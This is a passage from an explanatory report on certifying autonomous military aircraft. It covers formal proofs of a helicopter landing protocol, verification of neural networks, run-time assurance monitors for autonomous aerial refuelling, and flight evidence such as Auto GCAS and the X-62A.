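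The US Army may produce a better comparison. Aviation Today reported that a soldier used an autonomous helicopter for logistics missions at an exercise in autumn 2025. In March 2026, the Army announced that it had accepted its first H-60Mx, a Black Hawk for developing autonomy, and was planning "advanced operational testing". A useful report on those tests would include the number of successful landings, the landing zones the software rejected, and every time a person took control.

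## Mathematical proof of the rules a system must follow

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system always satisfies a specification. The model is a simplified mathematical description of the system, and the specification states in logic what the system must or must not do. A proof can cover every case if engineers can state exactly what has to be true, whereas a flight test shows only what a helicopter did in the places where someone flew it.

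Take the height-hold mode, whose code commands a climb when the mode is engaged and either the altimeter has failed or the height is below 50 feet. That line of code can serve as the model. A specification might be:

*If the mode is engaged and the height is below 50 feet, the software commands a climb.*

One way to check this is model checking, in which a program visits every state the model can reach and looks for one that breaks the specification. If the height can be any whole number of feet from 0 to 1,000, the mode on or off, and the altimeter working or failed, there are 4,004 states, and a computer can check them almost instantly. When the program finds a bad state, it reports how the system got there, which helps engineers fix the fault. However, every extra variable multiplies the number of states, so ten more yes-or-no conditions would raise the total to about 4 million.

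The other way is theorem proving, in which engineers derive the specification from the model by the rules of logic. If the height is below 50 feet, the condition "the altimeter has failed or the height is below 50" is true because its second half is true. The mode is engaged, so the code commands a climb. This argument doesn't depend on a particular height, so it holds for every height below 50 feet. A program called a theorem prover checks each step, but a person usually has to guide it. If she cannot complete a proof, the statement may be false, or she may not have found the right argument yet.

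Evidence for certification in civil aviation can already include mathematical proof. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can use formal methods. It is harder to apply these methods to a task that depends on a pilot's judgement.

### A landing task written as rules

Costello and Xu tried this in 2020 with the landing of a large helicopter on unprepared ground. They interviewed senior naval officers who decide when a pilot is ready to command a helicopter, and followed several junior pilots through the qualification process. From this they wrote requirements based on SWEEP, the check that pilots make before such a landing. They arranged the requirements as a state machine, which describes the stages a system can be in and the events that move it between them.

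| State | What the software does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A. Start | Checks the fuel | B if there is enough to get home, otherwise G |
| B. Check a zone | Picks a landing zone and runs the SWEEP check | C if the zone passes, otherwise A |
| C. Plan | Looks for a safe route to a hover above the spot | D if a route exists, otherwise A |
| D. Approach | Flies to the hover and keeps checking the zone | E if the zone still passes, otherwise A |
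| E. Descend | Descends and keeps checking | F if the zone passes until touchdown, otherwise A |
| F. On the ground | Ends the task | None |
| G. Return to base | Flies home for fuel | None |

If a check fails in state D or E, the helicopter flies its escape route back to the start.

The table is small enough to check by hand. The software can reach F only from E, E only from D, D only from C, and C only from B after a zone has passed. It therefore cannot land in a zone it has not checked.

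Costello and Xu also made a table of conditions and outcomes to show that the specification was consistent and complete. A specification is consistent if no situation leads to two different instructions, such as "continue" and "abort", and complete if every situation leads to some instruction.

They then divided a successful landing into ten conditions that must all be true, such as "the slope of the landing zone is adequate for the vehicle". They entered these in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a theorem prover that NASA has used to document requirements for autonomous aircraft. They then tried the rules on 11 imaginary landing zones. The rules accepted the first, which met all ten conditions, and rejected the others, each of which failed one.

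The eleven zones are few but well chosen, because they show that each of the ten conditions can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C requires this of tests for the most critical software.

### One rule and one landing zone

For software developers, Costello and Xu turned the specification into a flowchart, which they call a protocol. Before an approach, the software makes eight assessments, each with a yes-or-no answer. In plain logic, the rule is:

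*A zone is valid only if size AND slope AND obstruction AND wind AND power AND elevation AND way in AND way out are all acceptable.*

The limits below are the ones they suggest for the Navy's H-60 helicopter. The example zone is invented.

| Assessment | Limit | Example zone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across | 90 feet | 1 |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees nose to tail and 2 degrees side to side | 3 and 1 degrees | 1 |
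| Obstruction | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing | Clear | 1 |
| Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind below 5 | 12 and 7 knots | 0 |
| Power | At least 10 per cent to spare | 14 per cent | 1 |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet | 1,200 feet | 1 |
| Way in | A safe route to the hover | Exists | 1 |
| Way out | A safe escape route | Exists | 1 |

The result is 11101111. One of the statements in the PVS model, Lemma 3, applies here:

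*If the elevation OR the wind is outside its limits, the zone is NOT valid.*

The proof takes two steps. A zone is valid only if all its conditions hold. The wind condition does not hold, so the zone is not valid. The software returns to the start and looks for another zone. The same proof covers any crosswind over the limit, whether it is 7 knots or 40.

Costello and Xu showed the protocol to four naval commanders with the authority to qualify helicopter commanders. All four agreed that the assessments would be enough to qualify the software for this task, provided the assumptions behind them were valid. The same officers had helped develop the requirements, so their agreement is good evidence that the protocol captured what they meant, but it is not an independent opinion on whether the requirements were complete.

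### From "will do" to "will not do"

Costello and Xu's main idea is that the certifying expert should ask what an autonomous helicopter "will not do", because asking what it will do in every situation would require an impossible number of tests.

They give the example of an empty American football field at sea level on a calm day. Anywhere between the two 15-yard lines would pass the assessments, since the goalposts are an obstacle only near the ends. Nobody can predict which spot the software will choose. The clearance would let it land anywhere in that area, so the expert would not have to predict the spot, and she needs to know only that the software will not land where an assessment fails. (Strictly, a dead calm fails their own wind limit, which requires a headwind of at least 2 knots.)

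This question can be answered because the rules reduce every combination of light, weather, terrain and obstacles to eight yes-or-no answers. There may be millions of such situations, but the answers have only 256 possible combinations, and only 11111111 allows a landing. The expert does not need a list of the situations that produce each combination of answers.

Costello and Xu admit that their table of outcomes "may seem a trivial contribution". The logic is simple, because any rule that joins eight conditions with AND has exactly one combination that passes. But the table gives experts and programmers a precise statement to agree on before anyone writes the code, when mistakes are easiest to correct.

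This approach is limited because a helicopter that never lands satisfies every "will not" rule. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually does. The landing proof concerns safety properties, and the state machine still allows the software to reject one zone after another until the helicopter has to return for fuel. TALOS did much the same in the desert without breaking any of its limits.

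### What the proof takes for granted

Costello and Xu say their analysis is "not a formal verification of the software". It concerns the rules, and a programmer could still make a mistake when turning them into code. A full verification would also require them to replace each yes-or-no condition with a detailed definition and to justify every assumption.

The largest assumption is that the sensors give the software an adequate picture of its surroundings. Suppose one candidate zone in 20 contains a rock but is otherwise acceptable, and the obstacle detector misses one rock in 100. The software would then accept a zone with a rock about once in every 2,000 candidates:

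*1/20 × 1/100 = 1/2,000*

The proof would still be correct, because the software would have landed only in zones that its sensors reported as clear.

Costello's dissertation suggests a way to quantify this assumption. He simulated 729 combinations of errors in a radar and an infrared sensor, and measured how far the combined position estimate was from the true position at 10 and 20 nautical miles. He then fitted equations that predict this distance from the sensor errors, and compared their predictions with 25 further simulations. With similar equations for a landing, an expert could set a maximum acceptable error instead of requiring only that the sensors be "adequate". Costello did not test whether a sensor can recognise a rock.

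Most of the pilot's judgement lies in recognising obstacles. The obstruction assessment requires the circle to contain nothing "that would hinder a safe landing", and the specification assumes that the software can tell a threatening object from a harmless one. TALOS had trouble doing this in the desert, where it treated shrubs as obstacles. The four commanders' approval is compatible with those poor results because they approved the rules on the assumption that the software could classify what it detected.

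Landing is harder to specify than collision avoidance, the subject of much earlier work on certifying autonomy, because instruments can measure the distance two aircraft must keep apart but not whether a bush matters to a landing.

### Proving the wrong rule

A specification can pass a theorem prover's checks and still be bad. The landing protocol checks for obstacles only within the 75-foot circle, so a helicopter could follow the protocol perfectly and still choose a spot too close to people or a road, as TALOS did at Quantico.

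The size of the circle also needs checking. Costello and Xu describe it as 1.5 times the "rotor arch". If that means the diameter of the main rotor, which is about 54 feet on an H-60, the circle should be about 80 feet across. They may have meant something else or rounded the figure, but checking the logic in PVS could not reveal which number is right, because the logic works with either.

The state machine may have a more serious gap. It checks only in state A whether there is enough fuel to get home. Suppose the helicopter needs 600 pounds of fuel to get home and starts an approach with 650. If it uses 100 pounds on the approach and the escape route, it arrives back at the start with 550. The software then correctly orders a return to base, but the helicopter can't get there.

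A more detailed design could avoid this problem by requiring a larger fuel reserve. A model checker could also find the problem, but only if an engineer included fuel consumption in the model and had it check whether the helicopter could always get home.

Engineers can reduce this risk by asking people who did not write the specification to look for dangerous situations that it allows, and by testing the specification against past accidents and near misses. Both are forms of expert review, so the proof still depends on expert judgement.

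### Control, rules and principles

Some parts of an autonomous system suit formal verification better than others. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing such a system into three layers: one that handles reactive control, one that follows rules, and one that makes decisions based on principles when the rules are not enough.

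**Reactive control** keeps a helicopter steady when a gust hits it. It depends on forces and speeds that vary continuously, so engineers rely mainly on control theory, simulation and flight tests. They can sometimes prove that the helicopter will stay within certain limits, but the proof is only as reliable as their equations for the air and the helicopter.

The rule-following layer is best suited to proof. It includes the eight landing assessments and rules such as the requirement that a car stop at a red light. If the rules are explicit and the number of states is manageable, a model checker can search every state. A theorem prover can handle quantities with infinitely many possible values.

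**Decisions of principle** arise when rules conflict or when following them would cause harm. Fisher and colleagues' example is a car that briefly drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. A helicopter might need to make such a decision after an engine failure if every landing zone within reach fails an assessment. The landing protocol would require it to climb away and try again, which it could not do.

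Engineers could rank the principles, for instance by putting people on the ground ahead of the aircraft. They could then prove that the software never chooses an option it believes to be worse under that ranking, but not that the ranking is right or that the software's beliefs are true. Fisher and colleagues deliberately leave aside the question of what a good decision is, and note that cultures answer it differently. They write that German law at the time did not allow a driver to break the speed limit even to save a life.

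They also argue that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted as it did. A car might speed because it has the wrong speed limit in memory, or because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The first is a fault to repair, while the second may be a reasonable decision. Investigators can tell the two cases apart if the software records its goals and beliefs explicitly, which a neural network usually doesn't.

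The framework is useful for deciding which evidence to ask for, but in 2020 Fisher and colleagues reported that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for tools to check. Someone has to interpret each standard first and may make a mistake.

### Proofs about neural networks

A reviewer can read the landing rules, but she cannot read the weights of the network that might decide whether an object is a rock. Researchers have developed tools that prove some facts about such networks anyway. The problem, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines it, is to show that no input from a given set leads to an unsafe output. With *X* for the set of inputs and *S* for the unsafe outputs, the tool has to show that

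*f(x; w) is not in S, for every x in X*

For the refuelling network, *X* might contain every image that differs from one photograph by at most one brightness level out of 255 in each pixel. *S* might contain every position more than 10 centimetres from the basket's true centre. Even for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, *X* could contain 3^10,000 images, a number with more than 4,700 digits, so a tool cannot try them one at a time.

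The tools calculate with the whole set of inputs at once. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler shape that is certain to contain it. If every output in that shape is safe, the network is safe for all of those inputs.

Suppose a network has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. Two neurons each calculate max(0, *x*), and the output is the first minus the second. The output is therefore always 0, and an engineer wants to prove that it stays below 0.6. If the verification tool considers the neurons separately, each could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the tool can only show that the output is between −1 and 1, which is too wide a range to prove the limit of 0.6.

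The tool can then split the inputs into two ranges, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. Within each range the two neurons can differ by at most 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5 and the proof succeeds. A large network may need an enormous number of such splits. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and tools for large networks often return "unknown".

#### How far the tools have come

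Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) described neural network verification as an open problem, and the organisers did so again a year later. The table gives the best result by any one tool on four of the problem sets in the latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

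| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice obeys set rules over ranges of the aircraft's state | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimate stays within bounds or moves in the right direction when inputs change | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Recognition of 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one image do not change the answer | 127 | 33 | 40 |
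| Image classifiers trained to resist small changes | Not stated | Small changes to one image do not change the answer | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The collision-avoidance result shows progress. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons and five inputs. The original attempts to settle the 186 cases took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes per case. When a tool refutes a case, it supplies an input that breaks the rule, which engineers can study.

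The tools would settle a larger share of ordinary images than these results show, because the test sets favour difficult cases. The team behind the winning tool proposed the set with 100 kinds of object and removed easy cases from it, and the researcher who proposed the set in the last row chose many of its cases for their difficulty. But the property is much weaker, because it requires only that the network's answer stay the same when a picture is slightly altered. A proof can succeed even if that answer is wrong. Each proof also covers only slightly altered versions of one image, so engineers would need another for the next photograph.

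Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though accuracy may suffer. One competition network was trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. It classified about 84 per cent of test images correctly, and a tool could prove the result for 66 per cent. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified only 57 per cent correctly, and the result could be proved for 35 per cent. Eight levels is about 3 per cent of the brightness range, far less than the change when the sun comes out from behind a cloud.

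#### Whether to trust the tool

Verification tools can have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winning tool gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the tool in fourth place gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Rounding is another problem, because many tools' proofs are based on exact arithmetic, while computers calculate with rounded numbers.

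An aviation authority would want better assurance than a good competition score. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check. A separate, simpler program could then check the proof, so the authority would not have to trust the large program that found it.

#### Describing the inputs

A proof about all the images a camera might take also needs a precise description of those images, and "every image of a refuelling basket" has no such description. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. A tool may have to try every possible input unless the inputs have a structure it can use, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the text.

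One of the competition's problem sets shows a way to avoid this difficulty. It concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The researchers joined this network to a second one that generates the images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A tool can check ranges of these four numbers far more easily than ranges of thousands of pixel values.

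The Navy could do the same for refuelling, with inputs for the basket's position, the light and the background. A proof would then cover every image the second network can generate within the ranges of those inputs, but not images with spray on the lens if the network had never learned to generate them. Engineers would still have to compare the generated images with real ones.

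## Monitors that keep a system inside approved limits

When engineers cannot prove that a neural network will always produce safe outputs, they can use run-time assurance to check each output in flight and override dangerous ones before the aircraft acts on them. A simple, fully verified monitor checks the complicated function and switches control to a simpler one before the aircraft breaks a safety limit.

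Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace these monitors to a 1998 proposal called the simplex architecture, in which a simple, dependable controller protects a system from a more capable but less dependable one. The main standard for such monitors on uncrewed aircraft is F3269, from the standards body ASTM International. Its current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard uses the term "complex function" for the part that lacks the usual evidence, which could be a neural network, bought-in software without development records, or even a human pilot.

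### From a proposed action to a command

For an aircraft that uses a camera to find a refuelling basket, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The complex function proposes an action. The camera function reports the basket's position, and the aircraft prepares to move towards it.
2. An input manager checks the data that the monitor will use. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares related measurements with one another.
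3. The monitor predicts where the action would take the aircraft and compares the result with the limits.
4. A switch passes the action on if it is safe. Otherwise the switch connects the fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function.
5. The fallback flies a known manoeuvre, such as backing away. The monitor can return control to the complex function once its proposals are acceptable again.

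The monitor does not need to know why the complex function proposed a bad action. It needs only to detect the danger early enough.

### Taking over in time

The fallback must still be able to recover from the state in which it takes over. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state within the limits, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. The monitor must act before the system leaves the safe set.

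Suppose an uncrewed aircraft approaches a limit straight ahead at speed *v*. The monitor and controls take *τ* seconds to respond, and the fallback then slows the aircraft at a steady rate *a*. The aircraft stops in time if its distance from the limit, *d*, satisfies

*d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)*

The first term is the distance it covers during the delay, and the second is its braking distance. With a delay of half a second and braking of 2 feet per second every second, the distances are:

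| Closing speed | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 feet per second | 1 foot | 1 foot | 2 feet |
| 4 feet per second | 2 feet | 4 feet | 6 feet |
| 6 feet per second | 3 feet | 9 feet | 12 feet |

If the aircraft is 10 feet from the limit and closing at 4 feet per second, the monitor can wait until the distance falls to 6 feet. At 6 feet per second, it is already too late. The highest safe speed at 10 feet is about 5.4 feet per second, compared with 6.3 if there were no delay.

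This calculation assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay, but a faulty guidance function might be accelerating the aircraft. An aircraft that starts at 4 feet per second and accelerates at 2 feet per second per second during the delay needs 8.5 feet to stop. A monitor that must handle any fault has to allow for the greatest acceleration the aircraft can produce and for any error in the measured distance.

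The standard therefore separates the trigger threshold, where the monitor hands over control, from the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross. If the fallback cannot keep the aircraft inside those bounds, the run-time assurance system has failed. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor measurement to the end of the recovery.

Designers must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and the fallback can deal with it. If the monitor works only while the tanker's data link is up, and the fallback works only in turbulence no worse than moderate, the system covers only flight in which both conditions hold. Designers must keep the aircraft from using the complex function outside this coverage, because nothing there limits what the function does.

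### The 2021 summit and its refuelling concept

In June 2021, participants in a two-day online summit considered how the Navy could use this design to certify an autonomous function. The organisers held the summit with the National Airworthiness Council's AI working group, a year before the group's summit on gaps in machine-learning standards. According to Costello and Adams, the participants came from the Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA and FAA, from Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Aurora Flight Sciences, and from three universities.

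Government officials usually discuss certification with one company at a time. The summit used a hypothetical uncrewed aircraft so that competitors could speak openly in front of each other. The aircraft had to refuel without supervision from a tanker that trails a hose and basket. The participants agreed on a concept, which the working group later endorsed.

In this concept, the receiving aircraft may never enter a three-dimensional keep-out zone around the tanker. Conventional software uses differential GPS, a more precise form of satellite navigation, to bring the aircraft to the pre-contact position behind the basket. A learned function then locates the basket using a camera, and the aircraft steers its probe into the coupler, the socket at the basket's centre. After contact, the aircraft switches back to satellite navigation and pushes the basket forward so that fuel can flow. When it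 has enough fuel, it returns the basket to the contact point and backs away.

Throughout this sequence, a monitor checks that the receiver stays inside a "corridor of autonomy" behind the tanker. The corridor is also a clearance envelope, because the aircraft may choose its own movements only while it stays inside. Costello and Xu worked out the idea in more detail in 2023, using an F/A-18 fighter as the tanker. The table combines their figures with those of Costello and Adams.

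| Feature | Distance |
|---|---|
| Hose behind the tanker's refuelling pod | 43 of its 50 feet |
| Usual position of the basket | 42 feet behind the pod and 5 feet below it |
| Pre-contact position | 5 to 20 feet behind the basket |
| Refuelling position | About 10 feet forward of the contact point |
| Corridor | 5 feet in radius, extending 10 feet each way from the best refuelling point |
| Assumed error in satellite position relative to the tanker | 4 inches |
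| Coupler | 8 inches across |
| Error that still allows contact | Less than 4 inches |

A 4-inch error hardly matters in a corridor 10 feet wide, but it would use up the whole allowance for contact. Turbulence and the air pushed ahead of the receiver also move the basket. Satellite navigation can therefore keep the aircraft away from the tanker, but the concept also needs the camera function to guide the probe.

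Costello and Xu use the corridor mainly to limit what the camera function may accept as a basket. If it picks out the tanker's exhaust nozzles, for example, the system ignores them because they are outside the corridor. To limit the aircraft's movements, they add a cone that widens backwards from the edge of the coupler. The probe may be well off centre at 10 feet but must be nearly aligned at 5 inches. If the probe leaves the cone, the aircraft slows down and returns to the pre-contact position before trying again. Flight tests would have to determine the cone's exact dimensions.

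The corridor would also have to be longer. Costello and Adams want it to include both the basket's usual position and the refuelling position, with some room for deviation. The two positions are about 10 feet apart, so a corridor that extends 10 feet each way from one of them would end at the other.

### Why certifiers like the design

Experts can assess the monitor with their existing methods. A requirement such as "if the probe will leave the cone within one second, return to pre-contact" becomes code that a reviewer can trace and test, as she would for the height-hold mode. Costello and Adams point out that engineers can develop such a monitor under MIL-STD-882E and DO-178C because its behaviour follows fixed rules. Engineers can also check those rules with mathematical proof.

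The certifier then has less to establish about the network. Suppose it steers dangerously towards the tanker in 1 approach out of 1,000, and the monitor and fallback fail once in every 10,000 times they have to act. If those figures hold together, the collision rate is

*1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million approaches*

By the 3/*t* rule, supporting the first figure takes about 3,000 approaches without a dangerous error, and supporting the second takes about 30,000 trials of the monitor and fallback. Testing the collision rate directly would take 30 million approaches.

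The design could also make updates easier. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers do not have to verify the safety system again each time they change the complex function. A developer could retrain the camera function and keep the existing evidence about the monitor, though the new version might make errors in situations where nobody has tested the monitor.

Much of the burden of proof shifts to the monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that it needs the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed, so a monitor that prevents a fatal collision would be level A. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

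Costello and Adams also supplement the monitor, recommending EASA's learning assurance for the network and, as an extra precaution, a person to supervise the aircraft. The summit had assumed there would be no supervisor, so this recommendation partly restores a human role that the concept was meant to remove.

### Evidence from flight

#### Ground-collision avoidance

The strongest evidence comes from an example in the standard, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighters. In this example, the complex function is the pilot. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

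In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, his F-16 dropped from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been falling at roughly 900 feet per second, so one more second of delay would have used up much of the remaining height.

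According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, testing that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The 3/*t* rule gives an upper bound of about one failure in 560 recoveries, if the test conditions resembled those in service. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it had saved four pilots. Popular Science later reported 11, which may now be out of date. These counts do not give a success rate, which also requires the number of crashes the system should have prevented but did not.

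Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS, and that they often sounded too early. The accident rate per flight hour had not changed, partly because the warnings annoyed pilots, and some ignored them or switched them off. Warnings also could not help a pilot who was unconscious.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the designers of Auto GCAS gave preventing nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. The system waits until the last instant to act so that pilots can fly low on purpose, but waiting leaves less room for error in its prediction. Testers at Edwards Air Force Base kept adjusting the predictions and height margins after 2010 to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance activations.

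This record is encouraging for autonomy because Auto GCAS works without a model of how pilots make decisions. It protects against a confused or unconscious pilot by monitoring the aircraft. But the ground is stationary and mapped, whereas a refuelling monitor has to track a moving tanker a few dozen feet away.

#### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight-control software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests of a monitor on the aircraft during five flights in September 2024. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the monitor's limits.

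Their system, called Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the fallback's, because a sudden switch can disrupt the task. In simplified form:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command*

where *λ = e^(−βh)*. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the fallback took over now, and *h* is the smallest safety margin along that path. The constant *β* controls how close to the limit the fallback begins to have a noticeable effect. With an invented value of 0.01 per foot, the fallback would supply less than 1 per cent of the command at a margin of 500 feet, 37 per cent at 100 feet and all of it at zero.

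In one test, the limits were a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through both, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the system was set to limit the load on the aircraft to 4 g, or four times the force of gravity. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, and the load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.

According to the simplified equations behind the system, the load should not have overshot, but the real aircraft responded differently. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee no longer holds when the aircraft departs significantly from its model. The overshoot of a fraction of a g did no harm in this test, but a refuelling monitor would need a margin for errors of this kind.

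AI has also flown the X-62A. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes several flights in which a learned agent fought simulated opponents. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the aircraft's AI work does not include real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents. A human flew the Guardrails tests, so they don't show how the monitor would handle a learned function's mistakes, though the same method could supervise such a function.

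#### A flight termination system

On 13 September 2025, a Navy team tested an autonomous flight termination system on a NASA aircraft in California. Such a system ends a missile's flight if it strays towards people. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, explain that the aircraft stood in for the missile. The aircraft had a crew aboard, so the team checked only whether the system sent the right commands.

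The team deliberately sent the aircraft across pre-programmed boundaries. The system issued termination commands after the crossings and a simulated loss of GPS, and it disabled itself when the aircraft passed through a planned gate. Agte and colleagues report that the system passed every test, and that the tests cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods. The result comes from a single flight, and two of the researchers work for the Navy organisations that want missile programmes to adopt the technology.

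Despite its name, the termination system is automated rather than autonomous, because it follows fixed rules about positions and times. The test is therefore evidence about a monitor, but the monitor had no learned function to supervise. Its fallback is also unusually simple, because destroying a missile over an empty range is acceptable, while an aircraft flying a few feet behind a crewed tanker needs a gentler fallback.

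### Hazards that a boundary does not capture

The keep-out zone works because engineers can measure the distance between two aircraft. A monitor meant to stop a helicopter from landing beside people would need a camera to find them, so it would depend on a learned function and need all the evidence such a function requires. A cruder limit, such as TALOS's 11-inch rule for obstacles, would avoid this, but the monitor would then reject harmless shrubs, as TALOS did.

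The refuelling concept also depends partly on a learned function, because the cone starts at the coupler and the aircraft uses the camera function to locate the coupler. If the camera function places the basket a foot too far left, the cone shifts left too. The probe could then miss the coupler and strike the basket without appearing to leave the cone. The corridor would not catch this error, because a foot is small compared with its 5-foot radius. The monitor would still protect the tanker, but engineers would need an independent measurement of the basket's position to protect the basket and probe.

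### Shared sensors

A correct monitor can still fail if its data is wrong. In the refuelling concept, satellite navigation positions the aircraft before contact, guides it during fuel transfer and gives the monitor the corridor's location. If the navigation system reports a position 10 feet too far back, the aircraft may move forward to correct it without the monitor detecting a problem.

The standard's input checks catch some of these faults, such as an impossible heading of 400 degrees or an implausible position jump of 50 feet in a tenth of a second. But a position that drifts slowly can look normal. MCAS, the automatic function on the 737 MAX, acted on a false reading from one sensor, and a monitor that used the same reading could not have independently detected the error.

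Shared sensors also undermine the calculation that makes the design attractive. Suppose that in one of every ten dangerous approaches, the cause is a navigation fault that also misleads the monitor. The collision rate would then be at least

*1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000 approaches*

which is 1,000 times worse than the earlier figure. More tests of the monitor with good data would not reveal this. Engineers could reduce the risk by giving the monitor a separate sensor, such as a laser that measures the distance to the tanker, and by testing both functions with the same deliberate faults.

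### When the fallback is not safe

Some vehicles have an easy fallback. A car can often stop, a helicopter can often hover, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air. The refuelling aircraft's planned fallback is to fly away from the tanker, which requires knowing where the tanker is. If the satellite link fails while the probe is in the basket, the aircraft loses both the monitor's main measurement and the guidance it needs to return to the pre-contact position.

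Designers could add a second fallback that reduces power and descends by a fixed amount, using only the aircraft's own instruments. They would have to show that it works while the tanker is turning, in turbulence and with the hose still attached. A fallback that is safe at 20 feet may not be safe at contact. The coverage rule forbids autonomous refuelling in any condition where no fallback works.

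Civil designs often avoid this problem by making the pilot the last fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learned autopilot that has an automatic recovery function and that a pilot can switch off. The summit's aircraft has nobody on board and is assumed to have nobody supervising it, so its automatic fallback has to cover the cases a pilot would handle.

### Needless takeovers

A monitor can also defeat the mission by taking over when it doesn't need to. Suppose the final approach lasts 20 seconds, and the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of a needless takeover in each second. The chance of an uninterrupted approach is

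*0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82*

If the monitor has a 5 per cent chance of interrupting the attempt each second, the chance of completing it falls to about 36 per cent. If the aircraft has enough fuel for five attempts, there is about an 11 per cent chance that the monitor interrupts all of them. An aircraft that needs the tanker's fuel to get home could then crash into the sea, even though it was never in danger of hitting the tanker.

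Wider limits reduce needless takeovers but leave less time to recover from real errors. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between the complex function and the fallback. Blending commands could make the interventions smoother, but it may still stop the aircraft from reaching the basket if the limits are too cautious.

### Emergencies and cyber intrusion

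Costello and Xu write that experts from the Department of Defense, NASA and industry considered the approach a likely way to clear limited autonomous behaviour. Costello and Xu present no flight data for it, and they say that emergencies, hardware faults, sensor limitations and cyber intrusion must be evaluated before the fleet can use it.

An emergency can change which action is safest. If the tanker has an engine fire, returning to a point a few feet behind the basket could be the wrong response. Designers could add a rule to leave the area, but the receiver would first need a signal that there was a fire, and it might be short of fuel.

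Two sensors may rarely fail together by accident, but an intruder with access to the aircraft's data could falsify both readings so that they agree. An attacker who could change the stored dimensions of the corridor would not need to tamper with the camera function. The experts would therefore have to assess how the Navy protects the monitor's software, data and communications, as well as whether the monitor follows its rules.

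## Qualifying a machine in stages, as a pilot is qualified

A monitor can keep an aircraft inside approved limits, but someone has to decide how wide those limits should be at first and when to widen them. The Navy already makes similar decisions for its pilots. A new helicopter pilot starts as second pilot, takes on harder tasks as he masters the easier ones, and commands an aircraft only after convincing his commanding officer that he is ready. Several researchers have proposed qualifying autonomous systems in a similar way.

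### How a pilot becomes an aircraft commander

After learning to fly a particular helicopter, a Navy pilot joins a squadron for about 36 months. Costello and Xu write that to become a helicopter aircraft commander there, he first qualifies as second pilot and then works through a syllabus. He must pass all 17 events, totalling 36 flight hours, in the part that prepares him to land on unprepared ground. Naval rules also require at least 500 flight hours, including 150 in rotary-wing aircraft, though a senior officer can waive the minimums for a capable pilot when the mission requires it.

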